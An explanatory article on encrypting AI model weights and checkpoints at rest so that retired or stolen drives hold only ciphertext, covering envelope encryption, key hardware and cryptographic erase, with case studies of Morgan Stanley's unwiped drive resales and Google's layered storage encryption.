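# Encrypting AI model weights and checkpoints at rest so that retired drives can leave the facility

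## Retired drives, model weights and where encryption can sit

Encryption at rest means storing data in a form that nobody can read without a secret key. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies have long relied on it, largely because storage hardware gets lost, stolen or resold with data still on it. AI developers have a newer reason to use it, which is to protect a model's weights, the very large file of numbers that is the main product of an expensive training run. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's safeguards on its use. The weights are stored on ordinary drives, which eventually wear out.

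A developer can deal with a worn-out drive by guarding it until someone shreds it. That works if every drive reaches the shredder, and it gives up the warranty claim and the resale price. The alternative is to make sure that the drive never held anything readable. Software encrypts the weights before they reach the drive, and the keys stay elsewhere, in hardware built to protect them. A drive that later goes back to its manufacturer, or into a thief's van, should then hold only ciphertext, which is the usual word for data after encryption. (Plaintext is the same data in readable form.)

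### How drives leave a data center

At an annual failure rate of 1 percent, which is ordinary for hard disks, about 1,000 drives in a fleet of 100,000 fail each year, or nearly three a day. A technician cannot overwrite a drive that no longer accepts commands, but its magnetic platters or flash chips still hold data, and a recovery laboratory can often replace the broken electronics and read it. Manufacturers commonly want a failed drive back when they replace it under warranty, so operators have a reason to send out drives that nobody could wipe.

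Healthy drives leave too, and in much larger batches. Operators replace whole generations of storage when newer drives hold more data for the same power and floor space, and leased machines go back to the lessor. Working drives have resale value, so they often pass through brokers and disposal contractors, and each new holder relies on someone else's record that they were wiped. Those records can be wrong. Retired Morgan Stanley hardware reached buyers with customer data still readable.

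Discarded hardware also becomes more attractive to attackers as live systems get harder to break into. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the disposal guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that good access controls and encryption may push an attacker toward data left on media that was not wiped well enough before release. The guidance defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so an organization has to decide which attacker to plan for. For the weights of a leading model, it is reasonable to assume a foreign intelligence service with its own recovery laboratory.

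Hardware can also be stolen in transit. On August 29, 2026, six pallets of Nvidia hardware worth $11.4 million left Oakland, California, by truck for Fort Worth, Texas. Investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County, and police had announced no arrests by November 6, according to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026). The risk management firm Overhaul has tracked more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment since it began counting, and it reports a 34 percent rise in AI-related theft since 2024 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). The thieves appear to want hardware they can resell. Neither article mentions a retired drive or a stolen model, so the cases are weak evidence about theft of weights. However, Verisk CargoNet, which tracks cargo crime, told Fortune (2026) that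 servers are among the increasingly attractive targets. A used server moving between sites may still contain its drives, in which case someone who steals it for the chips also gets the data.

### What a drive may hold

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, which engineers also call parameters, are the learned numbers in that calculation. Their size on disk is simple to work out. Developers commonly store each weight in a two-byte format, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up

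10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or about 2 terabytes (TB).

Rounding each weight to one byte shrinks a trillion-weight model to 1 TB, and rounding to half a byte shrinks it to 500 gigabytes (GB), the capacity of a typical laptop drive. This rounding usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state, which lets the run resume after a crash. It holds the weights and usually the optimizer's running values as well. The optimizer is the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight at each training step. The common choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (the directions in which the weight should move) and one of their squares. Training programs typically store both averages in four bytes each, and they keep an extra four-byte copy of the weight, because two bytes are too coarse to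 register very small changes. The sum for each parameter is

2 (working weight) + 4 (precise copy) + 4 (average gradient) + 4 (average square) = 14 bytes,

which makes about 14 TB for the trillion-parameter model. A thief who only wants to run the model can throw 12 of the 14 away. The optimizer's values matter to someone who wants to carry on the training where the developer left off. Runs save checkpoints again and again, so a hundred retained ones would fill 1.4 petabytes, and the complete weights are in every one of them.

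How much of this ends up on a single drive depends on the storage design. The largest solid-state drives hold more than 100 TB, enough for seven such checkpoints. But large storage systems split files across many drives, so one drive out of a thousand might hold a thousandth of a checkpoint. A fragment is worth much less, since nobody can run a network with most of its layers missing, although a pallet of drives from the same system could fill many of the gaps. However, operators often put a full copy of the model on the drives inside the computing servers so that it loads quickly.

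Drives also hold data that nobody meant to keep. An operating system short of memory may move part of a program's working memory to disk, and a crashing program may leave a dump of its memory there. Solid-state drives have spare blocks that the operating system cannot address. The controller moves data in and out of these blocks to spread wear, so old copies can remain there after software has overwritten the file.

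### Four places to encrypt

Data passes through several layers of software and hardware on its way to a drive, and any of them can encrypt it. The data is plaintext until it reaches the layer that encrypts it, and ciphertext from there down to the drive. The key management service mentioned in two rows of the table is a separate service that stores keys, controls which programs may use them and logs each use.

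| Where encryption happens | Where the key lives | Who handles plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| The drive's own controller | On the drive, ideally locked by a secret from outside | The drive's firmware, the operating system and every program above it |
| The operating system's disk layer | In the server's memory while the disk is in use, with a locked copy usually on the disk | The operating system, its administrators and the programs they allow |
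| The storage service | In a key management service, with working keys in the storage servers' memory | The storage servers, their operators and the program that sent the file |
| The application | In a key management service, with a working key in the program's memory | The program and whoever controls the machine it runs on |

A self-encrypting drive has a chip that encrypts all data as it is written and decrypts it as it is read. This barely slows the drive, and it covers swapped memory, crash dumps and spare blocks. But the key leaves the building with the drive. If the operator never set an unlocking secret, the drive decrypts its contents for anyone who plugs it in. Even with a secret set, the protection depends on firmware that few customers can inspect. In 2018 Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University showed that several popular solid-state drives checked the password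 without using it to protect the key, so altered firmware could skip the check and read the data.

One level up, the operating system can encrypt each block just before sending it to the drive, as Linux does with dm-crypt and Windows with BitLocker. Administrators no longer have to trust the drive's firmware, and every file on the volume is still encrypted. Unlike a laptop, a server may restart with nobody there to type a passphrase, so administrators are tempted to leave the unlocking key in a file on the boot drive. If the whole chassis then goes to a reseller, the key leaves with the encrypted data. Fetching the key over the network at startup avoids this.

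Google encrypts data in its storage service, the program that accepts files over the network and spreads them across many drives. Such a service can give each piece of a file its own key and keep the controlling keys on other machines, so that after a shutdown no drive or storage server holds what is needed to read the data. Anyone who administers the running service can still read it.

Encryption in the application keeps plaintext even from the storage operator, who may work for a different company, because the training program encrypts the weights in its own memory and passes only ciphertext to the file system. However, it protects only the files the program was written to encrypt. It does not cover a debugging log or a second program that caches the decrypted weights on a local disk. Both storage-service and application encryption count as application-layer encryption, because the program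 that writes the data encrypts it before the drive receives it. A developer can add disk-layer encryption underneath to protect data the application layer misses, and there is a good case for doing so on drives that will leave the premises.

### Envelope encryption, step by step

Keeping keys away from the drives raises a problem of scale. A device that guards keys well is slow and small, and nobody wants to push 14 TB through it for every checkpoint. Envelope encryption gets around this with two kinds of key. A data key encrypts the weights themselves. A wrapping key encrypts only data keys, so that these can sit in encrypted form next to the data. Saving a checkpoint goes like this:

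1. The program obtains a new data key, 256 random bits (32 bytes), from its own random number generator or from the key management service.
2. It encrypts the checkpoint with that key. A usual choice is AES-256-GCM: AES is the standard cipher, and GCM is a way of applying it to long data that also yields a short tag for detecting changes. One GCM operation can cover at most about 69 GB, so a 14 TB checkpoint needs at least 204 pieces. Every piece gets its own nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same key.
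3. The program sends the data key to the key management service over a protected connection. The service encrypts it under the wrapping key and sends back the result, the wrapped key, which is a few dozen bytes long. (If the service generated the data key, it supplies both versions at once and this step falls away.)
4. The program writes the encrypted pieces to storage together with the nonces, the tags, the wrapped key and a label saying which wrapping key applies. It then erases the plain data key from memory.

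To read the file back, the program goes through the exchange in the other direction:

5. It reads the wrapped key and the label, and sends both to the key management service.
6. The service checks who is asking and whether that program has permission, logs the request, unwraps the data key and returns it.
7. The program decrypts the pieces, checks each tag and loads the weights into memory. It discards the data key when it has finished.

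The drive holds the ciphertext and a wrapped key that is useless without the service that unwraps it. This also allows data to be destroyed remotely through cryptographic erase, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. Cryptographic erase is the only sanitization technique that the 2025 revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* still describes in detail. For the others, the guidelines refer readers to other standards.

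If a drive is already missing, the developer cannot cryptographically erase it by deleting the wrapped data key, because a copy of that key is on the drive. The developer must instead destroy the wrapping key, which may also protect a hundred other checkpoints. Before doing so, it must unwrap the data keys of the files it wants to keep and wrap them again under a new wrapping key. This is quick because each data key is only 32 bytes. Routinely replacing wrapping keys does not protect the data on the lost drive if the service keeps the old ones, which services often do to keep old files readable.

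### Hardware for the keys and for the plaintext

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. It generates the wrapping key internally. Outside programs can ask it to wrap or unwrap a data key, but in normal operation they never receive the wrapping key. Many HSMs erase their contents if someone opens the case. US agencies recommend HSMs for keys that protect AI systems. However, an HSM cannot distinguish a legitimate request from a malicious one made with valid credentials. Someone who steals a wrapped data key and an engineer's login can ask the HSM to unwrap the key, and the only remaining protections are the permission check and the log.

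Weights must be in plaintext while a processor computes with them, and an enclave limits who can read them during that time. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. The processor enforces the isolation and, in most designs, encrypts the enclave's memory. Early enclaves were too small for a large model, but recent data center processors can isolate an entire virtual machine, and some graphics processors can be included in the isolated environment. Enclaves protect retired drives indirectly. If the data key exists in plaintext only inside enclaves, an administrator is much less likely to copy it, accidentally or deliberately, to a place where someone who has the drive could later get it.

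Before a key management service releases a key, it must verify that it is dealing with a real enclave running the expected program. It does this through attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running in the enclave and the service checks that statement. This check is central to a scheme named the Weight Custody Manifest. Attestation does not show whether the software writes plaintext to a disk, so a reviewer has to check the code for that.

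### Why nobody guesses the key

A person who buys a retired drive can try to decrypt it for as long as they like, with no one to lock them out after ten attempts. The defense is the number of possible keys. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷. Suppose the attacker owns a billion machines and each tests a billion billion keys per second, which is far beyond any existing computer. Together they test 10²⁷ keys per second, or about 3.2 × 10³⁴ per year. On average the right key turns up halfway through the search:

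(5.8 × 10⁷⁶ keys) ÷ (3.2 × 10³⁴ keys per year) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴² years.

A large quantum computer would speed up an attacker's search for the key, but not enough to make it practical. Grover's algorithm, the best known general quantum search, would cut the work to roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion steps per second, that would still take around 10²² years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Splitting the job among many quantum machines helps far less than it does with ordinary ones.

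All of this assumes a random key. Programs sometimes derive the key from a passphrase instead, which lets an attacker guess passphrases rather than keys. An eight-character passphrase drawn from the 95 characters on a standard keyboard has 6.6 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, and a system testing a trillion per second would try them all in under two hours. Deliberately slow derivation functions make guessing take much longer, but a short passphrase is still much easier to guess than a random 256-bit key.

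### Four conditions for letting a drive go

With brute force out of the way, the claim that an encrypted drive can safely leave the facility comes down to four conditions:

1. The software encrypted everything on the drive before writing it.
2. No usable key is on the drive, and nobody hostile can obtain one later.
3. The software used the cipher correctly.
4. The protection outlasts the value of the weights.

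Complete coverage is the easiest of these to get wrong without noticing. Turning on encryption partway through a drive's life leaves earlier data in place, and on a solid-state drive that data may persist in spare blocks even after the software rewrites every file. NIST's 2014 edition, which Chandramouli and Hibbard superseded, already warned against using cryptographic erase where sensitive data had reached a device before encryption was on. An operator can test a working drive by reading blocks at random. Good ciphertext looks like noise and does not compress, whereas unencrypted two-byte weights do, because most of them have similar magnitudes. If one block in a thousand were plaintext, about 4,600 random samples would give a 99 percent chance of hitting at least one. The test cannot reach the spare blocks or be run on a dead drive, so for failed drives the operator has to rely on how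 the system was set up from the start.

Examining the drive cannot establish the condition about keys, because a data key may survive in a backup, an old configuration file or another machine's memory dump. Someone could also keep the drive until the wrapping key is exposed. If that key still existed three years later, a break-in at the key management service or a bribed administrator would make the drive readable, even though it was unreadable on the day it left. Destroying the wrapping key when the drive retires prevents this later attack, but requires rewrapping the data key for every file that stays in service.

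Correct use of the cipher sounds like a formality, and with weights it has a particular sting. GCM works by generating a stream of random-looking bits from the key and the nonce and combining it with the data through exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that cancels itself when applied twice. If a program uses the same key and nonce for two files P₁ and P₂, the stream S is the same for both, and the ciphertexts C₁ and C₂ give

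C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

The key cancels out, so anyone who knows one of the files can compute the other. AI developers sometimes publish the weights of an older model while keeping a newer one secret. If a faulty program had encrypted both with the same key and nonces, in the same layout, an attacker could use the published weights to recover the secret ones without testing any keys.

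How long the encryption must last depends on which harm the developer wants to prevent. A model loses much of its commercial value once competitors overtake it, perhaps within a year or two, but a model that could help someone build a weapon stays dangerous for longer. A developer cannot re-encrypt a drive it no longer owns, so the choices it made when writing the data are final. AES-256 has a very wide security margin, but the protection on the data keys may be weaker. Some systems encrypt, or wrap, these keys with public-key methods such as RSA, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break with Shor's algorithm, and the wrapped key is stored on the drive with the ciphertext. Wrapping with a 256-bit symmetric key held in an HSM avoids that weakness.

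## Morgan Stanley: drives sold with readable data

In 2016 the wealth management arm of Morgan Stanley, the US bank, closed two data centers and paid a contractor to wipe the drives. About a year later a stranger in Oklahoma emailed to say he had bought some of them online and could read the firm's data. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. The drives held customer records rather than model weights, but a lab's drives might leave the same way, through a contractor and a chain of resellers.

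### How the drives reached buyers

The data centers were in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. A moving and storage company bid for the work together with an electronics disposal firm, which the SEC calls IT Corp A. Under the 2014 contract, the mover would collect the equipment, IT Corp A would wipe it, and Morgan Stanley would get inventories, certificates of destruction and 60 to 70 percent of the resale price. However, Morgan Stanley formally approved only the mover, which had no experience of destroying data.

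The mover took away about 4,900 devices and about 8,000 backup tapes. Many of the devices stored no data, but 53 were disk arrays containing about 1,000 hard drives in total. At first the mover delivered equipment to IT Corp A, which logged each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could have checked at any time but never did. Early in the project the mover stopped working with IT Corp A, so the log entries and the certificates stopped.

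The mover then began selling unwiped drives to another company, IT Corp B, which Morgan Stanley had never vetted. IT Corp B could wipe drives, but the mover never asked it to, and IT Corp B understood that these had already been wiped. It issued "certificates of indemnification," which stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and the risk of loss. The mover emailed these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. Anyone who opened them would have seen an unfamiliar company's letterhead and no record of wiping. Morgan Stanley did not review them and kept paying the mover to wipe the drives.

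The SEC does not name the vendors, but Morgan Stanley did in an August 2021 court filing covered by the trade publication Resource Recycling (2021). By that account, Triple Crown sold the devices to AnythingIT, which sold them to KruseCom, which destroyed some and sold the rest online. Morgan Stanley's lawyers accused AnythingIT of failing to wipe the drives. AnythingIT replied that it had only bought liquidated equipment and had not been hired to wipe it. The SEC's findings about IT Corp B, whose role matches AnythingIT's, support that reply.

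On October 25, 2017, an IT consultant emailed Morgan Stanley from Oklahoma to say that it should be following "some very stringent guidelines on how to deal with retiring hardware." Morgan Stanley bought his drives back and started looking for the others. In June 2021 it obtained 14 more from a later buyer, and forensic analysts found at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information on 13 of them. When the SEC issued its order in September 2022, the vast majority of the drives were still missing. The only evidence that anyone destroyed the 8,000 tapes is an email from IT Corp B, sent about 18 months after the supposed incineration.

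Keeping the drives together also made them easier to read. Each array's controller split data across its drives, a technique called striping, so reading the data required most of the drives, in the right order. Morgan Stanley's rules advised against moving several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. The mover left the drives in their shelves, and IT Corp B resold the shelves with the drives still inside. Striping would do little to protect a lab's checkpoints if a whole rack went to the same buyer.

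### The branch servers

Morgan Stanley's branch offices had small servers, called Wide Area Application Services devices, that kept fragments of recently opened documents so that staff did not have to wait for the data center. These are the only devices the SEC describes as able to encrypt data. The SEC found unencrypted customer data on some of the data center equipment, but made no finding about whether that equipment could encrypt data.

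The branch servers had an encryption feature, but Morgan Stanley left it off until 2018. Even then, a flaw in the manufacturer's software meant that the feature encrypted only new data. Older data stayed readable until new data overwrote it.

The firm retired about 500 of these servers in 2019. In February 2020 it realized that four were missing and discovered the encryption flaw. In 2021 it checked its records for all the branch devices it had ever used, including those retired before 2019, and could not find another 38. All 42 potentially held unencrypted customer data. Any retired before 2018 had never had encryption switched on. S&P Global, summarizing a Reuters report on court papers, wrote that the company later recovered the servers that went missing after a 2019 transfer to a vendor, but the SEC does not mention a recovery.

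In July 2020 the firm notified about 15 million customers of the data center incident and wrote to those whom the first four missing servers might have affected. The letter from Morgan Stanley (2020) described a missing server that had stored information on "encrypted disks" and a flaw that could have left small amounts of previously deleted data unencrypted. It did not mention that the encryption had been off until 2018. The SEC's description is broader because it covers any old data that had not been overwritten, deleted or not. An asset register that lists a disk as encrypted can mislead in the same way, because it records the current setting but not what the disk stored before.

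### Why old data stays readable

Storage encryption normally encrypts data only as it is written to the disk, so existing data stays unencrypted until it is rewritten. An engineer who turns on encryption for a disk already in use has to either erase the disk and start again or have the software read every old block and write it back encrypted.

HyTrust's *Encrypting a Disk Using the CLI*, a manual for disk encryption software, lets operators either encrypt the data already on a disk or clear the disk first. Encrypting the existing data on a 10 TB hard disk that reads and writes at 200 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours, half for reading and half for writing. Riverbed's *datastore encryption type*, a manual page for a network appliance, instructs operators to clear the data store and restart after enabling encryption. Clearing it loses little on a device like Morgan Stanley's branch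 servers, since the original documents are in the data center.

Conversion has to go block by block because deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the file system's index. The contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them, and software that converts one file at a time will miss them.

Without a conversion, old data disappears only as fast as new data happens to replace it. Suppose a disk has N blocks and each new write lands on one of them at random. The chance that a given block escapes a single write is 1 − 1/N. After the disk has written w times its own capacity, or wN blocks, the expected share that still holds old data is

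(1 − 1/N)^(wN) ≈ e^(−w).

If writes land uniformly at random across the disk, 37 percent of the old data remains after writes totaling the disk's capacity, 5 percent after three times that amount and 0.7 percent after five times. On a 1 TB disk, 0.7 percent is about 7 GB. Real writes are less evenly spread, so the least-used blocks can keep their old contents for much longer.

Random sampling could have caught the flaw if the operator had read the blocks directly from the disk, bypassing the encryption software. The SEC found that Morgan Stanley had failed to monitor the encryption on these devices.

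Solid-state drives make the problem worse because old copies of data can survive an overwrite. Flash memory cannot change data in place. It writes in small pages but erases only in blocks of many pages, so the drive's controller writes the new version to a fresh page and updates its map of where data is stored. The old page stays intact until the controller erases its block, though the server can no longer read it. The SEC does not specify which kind of disk the branch servers used.

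For *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote recognizable patterns to drives, tried to erase them, then took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly to measure how much data survived. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200. The drives contained 6 to 25 percent more flash than their advertised capacity, and one held up to 16 stale copies of some files.

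They also tested overwriting, because converting a drive to encrypted form amounts to overwriting it once. Of eight drives they overwrote from start to finish, one was clean after a single pass and six needed two. The last still had about 1 GB of old data after 20 passes. Erasing single files worked even less well, as all 13 published methods left recoverable data, in the worst case about three quarters of the file's contents. A lab that encrypts a checkpoint file and saves it over the original should therefore expect some of the plaintext to remain on the drive.

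The drives' built-in erase commands were unreliable too. Of the seven drives on which Wei and colleagues could check the command, four carried it out reliably, and one reported success but left all its data intact. Those drives are now about 15 years old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current hardware. But flash still cannot overwrite data in place, and controllers still keep spare blocks. On a drive advertised as 100 TB, even 6 percent extra would be 6 TB, enough for three copies of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per weight.

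### What encryption would have fixed

Regulators mostly penalized Morgan Stanley for poor oversight. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in its *Consent Order* (2020) for failing to assess the risks of retiring the hardware, vet and monitor the vendor, and keep an inventory of the customer data on the devices. The order does not mention encryption. The SEC added $35 million in 2022, and six states settled for $6.5 million in 2023. Customers who sued got a $60 million fund, and Morgan Stanley also paid about $7 million in administrative costs, according to the plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2021). The penalties and settlements total $161.5 million, excluding those administrative costs.

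The Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023) records the six states' conclusion that proper vendor controls and hardware inventories could have prevented both incidents. That is plausible, because a firm that checks each serial number against a certificate notices when the certificates stop. But these controls have to work every time, with every contractor, and Morgan Stanley's failed repeatedly. It has no records of how many devices the same mover took from its New York City data center in 2016, or what they held. In May 2017, two months after learning of problems with the mover's record keeping, it lowered its risk rating for the mover from "Moderate" to "Low."

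If Morgan Stanley had encrypted everything from the first write and kept the keys elsewhere, the consultant in Oklahoma would have bought drives with no readable data. Nearly all of these failures could still have happened, including the mover switching subcontractors and billing for wiping, and the disappearance of the 42 servers. But Morgan Stanley would have lost used equipment and overpaid some invoices, without leaking customer data.

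How well encryption would have protected the data depends largely on where the key was stored. The arrays were sold with their drives in place, so a key stored in an array's controller would have gone to the buyer too. The branch servers went missing as complete machines. Riverbed's appliance keeps its encryption key in a password-protected vault on the device, so a thief who takes the appliance also takes the key, and the data is only as safe as the vault. The backup tapes would have needed encryption too.

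Even if the drives had been encrypted, Morgan Stanley would have needed an inventory of them. A company that loses an encrypted drive needs to show that it was encrypted and know which key to destroy. If it cannot identify the drive, it has to assume that the data can be read. Morgan Stanley's poor records of what was on each device probably help explain why it notified 15 million people.

The states' settlement requires Morgan Stanley to encrypt customer data at rest where feasible, but not as a replacement for destruction. The firm must also keep destroying data-bearing equipment on site where possible and keep prohibiting its disposal vendors from reselling hardware that contains customer data. That caution makes sense for a company that stored data unencrypted for years. It is less convincing for drives that have only ever held ciphertext, for which the federal disposal guidance allows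 cryptographic erase.

### A lab that starts encrypting late

Morgan Stanley was not storing model weights, so applying its case to an AI developer is an inference. If a lab runs a cluster with 10,000 solid-state drives for a year before turning on encryption, all of those drives may contain old plaintext. At a 1 percent annual failure rate, about 300 of them will fail over the next three years, and nobody can wipe them once they fail. The safest policy is to treat any drive that has ever held plaintext weights as permanently unencrypted and shred it on site. Only drives that have never held plaintext weights should go back to a manufacturer or a reseller.

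A drive installed after the switch may still not qualify, because storage systems constantly move data to fill new drives evenly or rebuild the contents of failed ones. If the system copies old blocks unchanged, plaintext from before the switch ends up on the newer drives. The lab has to encrypt old files before the system moves them, or mark every drive that receives them. It also has to find the extra copies that training software leaves on the servers' own disks.

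The unencrypted data left on the drives may be worth less than the lab's newest weights. If encryption starts on day 60 of a 100-day training run, the plaintext comes from the first 60 days, when the model was weaker. However, a thief with enough computing power and suitable data could resume training from a day-60 checkpoint and skip more than half of the run. The drives may also contain finished models from earlier runs, which the thief could use immediately.

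To apply any of this, the lab needs a record of each drive's serial number, its installation date, whether it has ever held plaintext, which wrapping key covers its contents and who has had custody of it. In 2017 the same mover certified that it had destroyed 61 Morgan Stanley servers containing 244 drives, but the SEC reports that the serial numbers did not match the firm's list. Each drive bore more than one number, and the two companies had written down different ones. The drives had already been destroyed, so Morgan Stanley had to get information from the manufacturers to confirm that they had been its own. A lab can avoid such a mismatch by having software read the number from each drive electronically at installation and again at removal.

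## Google: encrypting data above the drives

Google builds encryption into its storage systems, so the drives in its data centers should never receive readable data like that on Morgan Stanley's disks. Even so, for nearly two decades Google overwrote its retired drives and crushed or shredded those it could not overwrite. In late 2025 it began to switch from overwriting drives to deleting the encryption keys.

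Google Cloud's *Default encryption at rest* is the fullest description of the system. Google last revised it in May 2024 and was still publishing it in December 2026. Because it is Google's own account of its design, it is better evidence of how the system should work than of how often it fails.

### One file on its way to the drives

Suppose an AI developer uploads the weights of a trillion-parameter model, a 2 TB file, to Google's Cloud Storage service. The storage system cuts the file into chunks of up to several gigabytes each. At 4 GB per chunk, the file becomes 500 chunks.

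The system generates a separate data key for each chunk and encrypts the chunk with it, normally using AES-256. No two chunks share a key, even if they belong to the same customer or are on the same machine. When a customer changes a chunk, the system encrypts the new version under a new key, which also rules out one way of repeating a key and nonce.

The system then uses ordinary envelope encryption. Keystore, Google's central key management service, wraps the data keys, and the storage system keeps each wrapped key with its chunk. The 500 data keys for a 2 TB file total 16,000 bytes, so Keystore handles very little data.

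Google encrypts the chunks before it writes them to a disk, and it copies them between machines and data centers in encrypted form. Each drive then encrypts them again with its own device-level key. Google Cloud explains in its infrastructure security overview that encrypting data before it reaches the drive protects against threats such as malicious disk firmware. If the firmware leaked the drive's key, it would expose only chunks that are still encrypted.

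When a program requests the file, the storage system checks whether the program may read each chunk. Keystore separately checks whether the storage system may use the wrapping key, then unwraps the data key and returns it. The storage system usually decrypts the chunk and passes the plaintext to the program.

### The keys above the data keys

Each storage service has one or more wrapping keys in Keystore, and customers share them by default. Most storage systems add their own intermediate wrapping keys so they can respond quickly without using the top-level key for everything.

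Google encrypts Keystore's wrapping keys under a keystore master key. A smaller service, Root Keystore, holds that master key on dedicated machines in each data center. Root Keystore is protected by another key, which normally exists only in the working memory of those machines. When one of them starts up, it gets this key from others that are already running, so a drive retired from a Google data center should never contain it. Google also keeps a backup of the key on secure hardware devices in safes at several sites, in case every machine in a region restarts at once. Only a few employees can open the safes.

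Keystore runs on regular production servers, in thousands of copies around the world. Storage systems cannot export its wrapping keys, and Keystore logs each use of them. But a server must hold a wrapping key in memory to use it, so an attacker who fully controlled a Keystore server might be able to copy the key. Google relies more on the security of its servers and software than on tamper-resistant hardware to protect these keys.

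Keystore can replace wrapping keys on a schedule, but it keeps the old ones to decrypt old data. It also backs them up, and Google describes the keys as "indefinitely recoverable." A cloud company has good reason to do this, because losing a wrapping key would make its customers' data unreadable. But it also means that the key to the chunks on a retired drive may exist for as long as the drive does.

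### What one retired drive contains

A 20 TB drive has room for 5,000 chunks of 4 GB, probably from many different customers, and may hold no part of the developer's file. If Google kept three copies of each of the file's 500 chunks and spread them at random over 10,000 drives, the 1,500 copies would average 0.15 per drive.

If the drive did contain one of the chunks, its new owner would need several more things to read it:

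- the drive's device-level key, to remove the lower layer of encryption;
- the chunk's wrapped data key, which is probably on the drive already because Google stores it with the chunk;
- the wrapping key, or a stolen identity that Keystore would accept as the storage system's.

The owner would then have 2 billion of the model's trillion weights, or 0.2 percent, and could not run the model. The remaining 499 chunks would be on other drives, and the owner would also need to identify them and put them in the right order.

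Splitting a file protects a small model much less. A single 4 GB chunk can hold a complete model with 2 billion parameters, or many thousands of customer records.

### How far a leaked key reaches

The table assumes that an attacker has the 20 TB drive and, except in the last row, has already removed the drive's own encryption.

| Leaked key | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|
| One data key | One chunk, or 4 GB |
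| An intermediate wrapping key | Every chunk whose data key it protects |
| A service's wrapping key | Every chunk the service wrote under that version of the key |
| The keystore master key | Potentially every chunk, if the attacker also has Keystore's encrypted wrapping keys |
| The drive's device-level key | Nothing that the storage system encrypted |

Separate data keys do not necessarily reduce the average amount of data that leaks. Suppose each key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. With one key for the whole file, the expected loss is 0.1 percent of the file. With 500 keys it is still 0.1 percent, or half a chunk. The difference is in the chance of losing everything, which is 1 in 1,000 with a single key. With 500 keys that leak independently, it is

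(1/1,000)⁵⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰.

This suits weights particularly well, because most of their value is in having the complete set. But the calculation assumes that keys leak independently, which isn't true if the wrapping key leaks, because anyone who has it can unwrap all 500 data keys. If a service keeps 100 petabytes under one wrapping key, that key opens 25 million chunks. The attacker still needs the encrypted chunks, so the leak is much more serious if old drives are already in circulation.

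How much data Google encrypts with each key depends on the service. According to its list of services, Google Cloud uses several keys for each virtual disk in Compute Engine, its service for renting virtual machines, and one or more for each table in the BigQuery database. Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs, uses a key that is shared between customers and changes every 30 days. A single leaked data key may therefore expose more of a developer's checkpoints if they are saved to a virtual disk than if they are saved to Cloud Storage.

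### Erasing drives that are already encrypted

In its older disposal process, Google treated encryption as one safeguard among several. As Google Cloud described it in May 2024, the company tracked storage equipment by barcode and asset tag from purchase to destruction. When a hard drive was retired, authorized staff overwrote it with zeros and verified in several steps that it contained no data. If they could not erase it, they stored it securely until they could crush or shred it. Google said the purpose was to prevent laboratory attacks on retired drives.

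Google also makes a contractual commitment to customers. In a June 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, the company commits to erase retired disks in several steps, have at least two independent validators confirm the result and log it by serial number. Erased disks return to inventory for reuse. Google also audits each facility regularly, while Morgan Stanley had no comparable check on its mover.

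*The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025) announced that Google would start moving from overwriting to cryptographic erase in November 2025. Pescitelli, who directs information security for Google's data centers, wrote that the size and complexity of modern drives had made overwriting unsustainable. The old process also led Google to destroy a "significant number" of devices each year because they failed verification. The contract does not specify overwriting, so its wording fits either method. Physical destruction continues. In July 2026, Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* still listed a "crusher room" among the layers of security at its data centers.

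Pescitelli refers to deleting "media encryption keys," the usual name for the keys inside a self-encrypting drive. Deleting these device-level keys makes sense because they are the only keys that belong to a single drive. Google cannot destroy a chunk's data key whenever a drive retires, because copies of the chunk on other drives are encrypted with it. Destroying the wrapping key would make millions of other chunks unreadable.

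Deleting the device-level key addresses the main weakness of the upper layer, whose wrapping keys last indefinitely. Someone who stole a wrapping key years later could not use it to read the drive, provided that the device-level key was really gone. The lower layer also covers more data, because Google applies device encryption to all data in its production data centers and storage-system encryption to all user data. A stray file that bypassed the storage system would therefore be protected only by device encryption.

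It is hard to be sure that a drive has deleted its key, and engineers at the cloud companies have had doubts for years. In *OCP L.O.C.K*, a joint presentation from Google and Microsoft, Huffman and Prewitt (2024) showed several ways to build drive encryption badly. In one, the drive checks a password that does nothing to protect the key, which is the kind of flaw Meijer and van Gastel found in 2018. In another, the drive uses the password properly, but an attacker can extract the keys through a debugging port or by disturbing the chip while it runs. Huffman and Prewitt described destruction as the default policy for drives leaving a data center.

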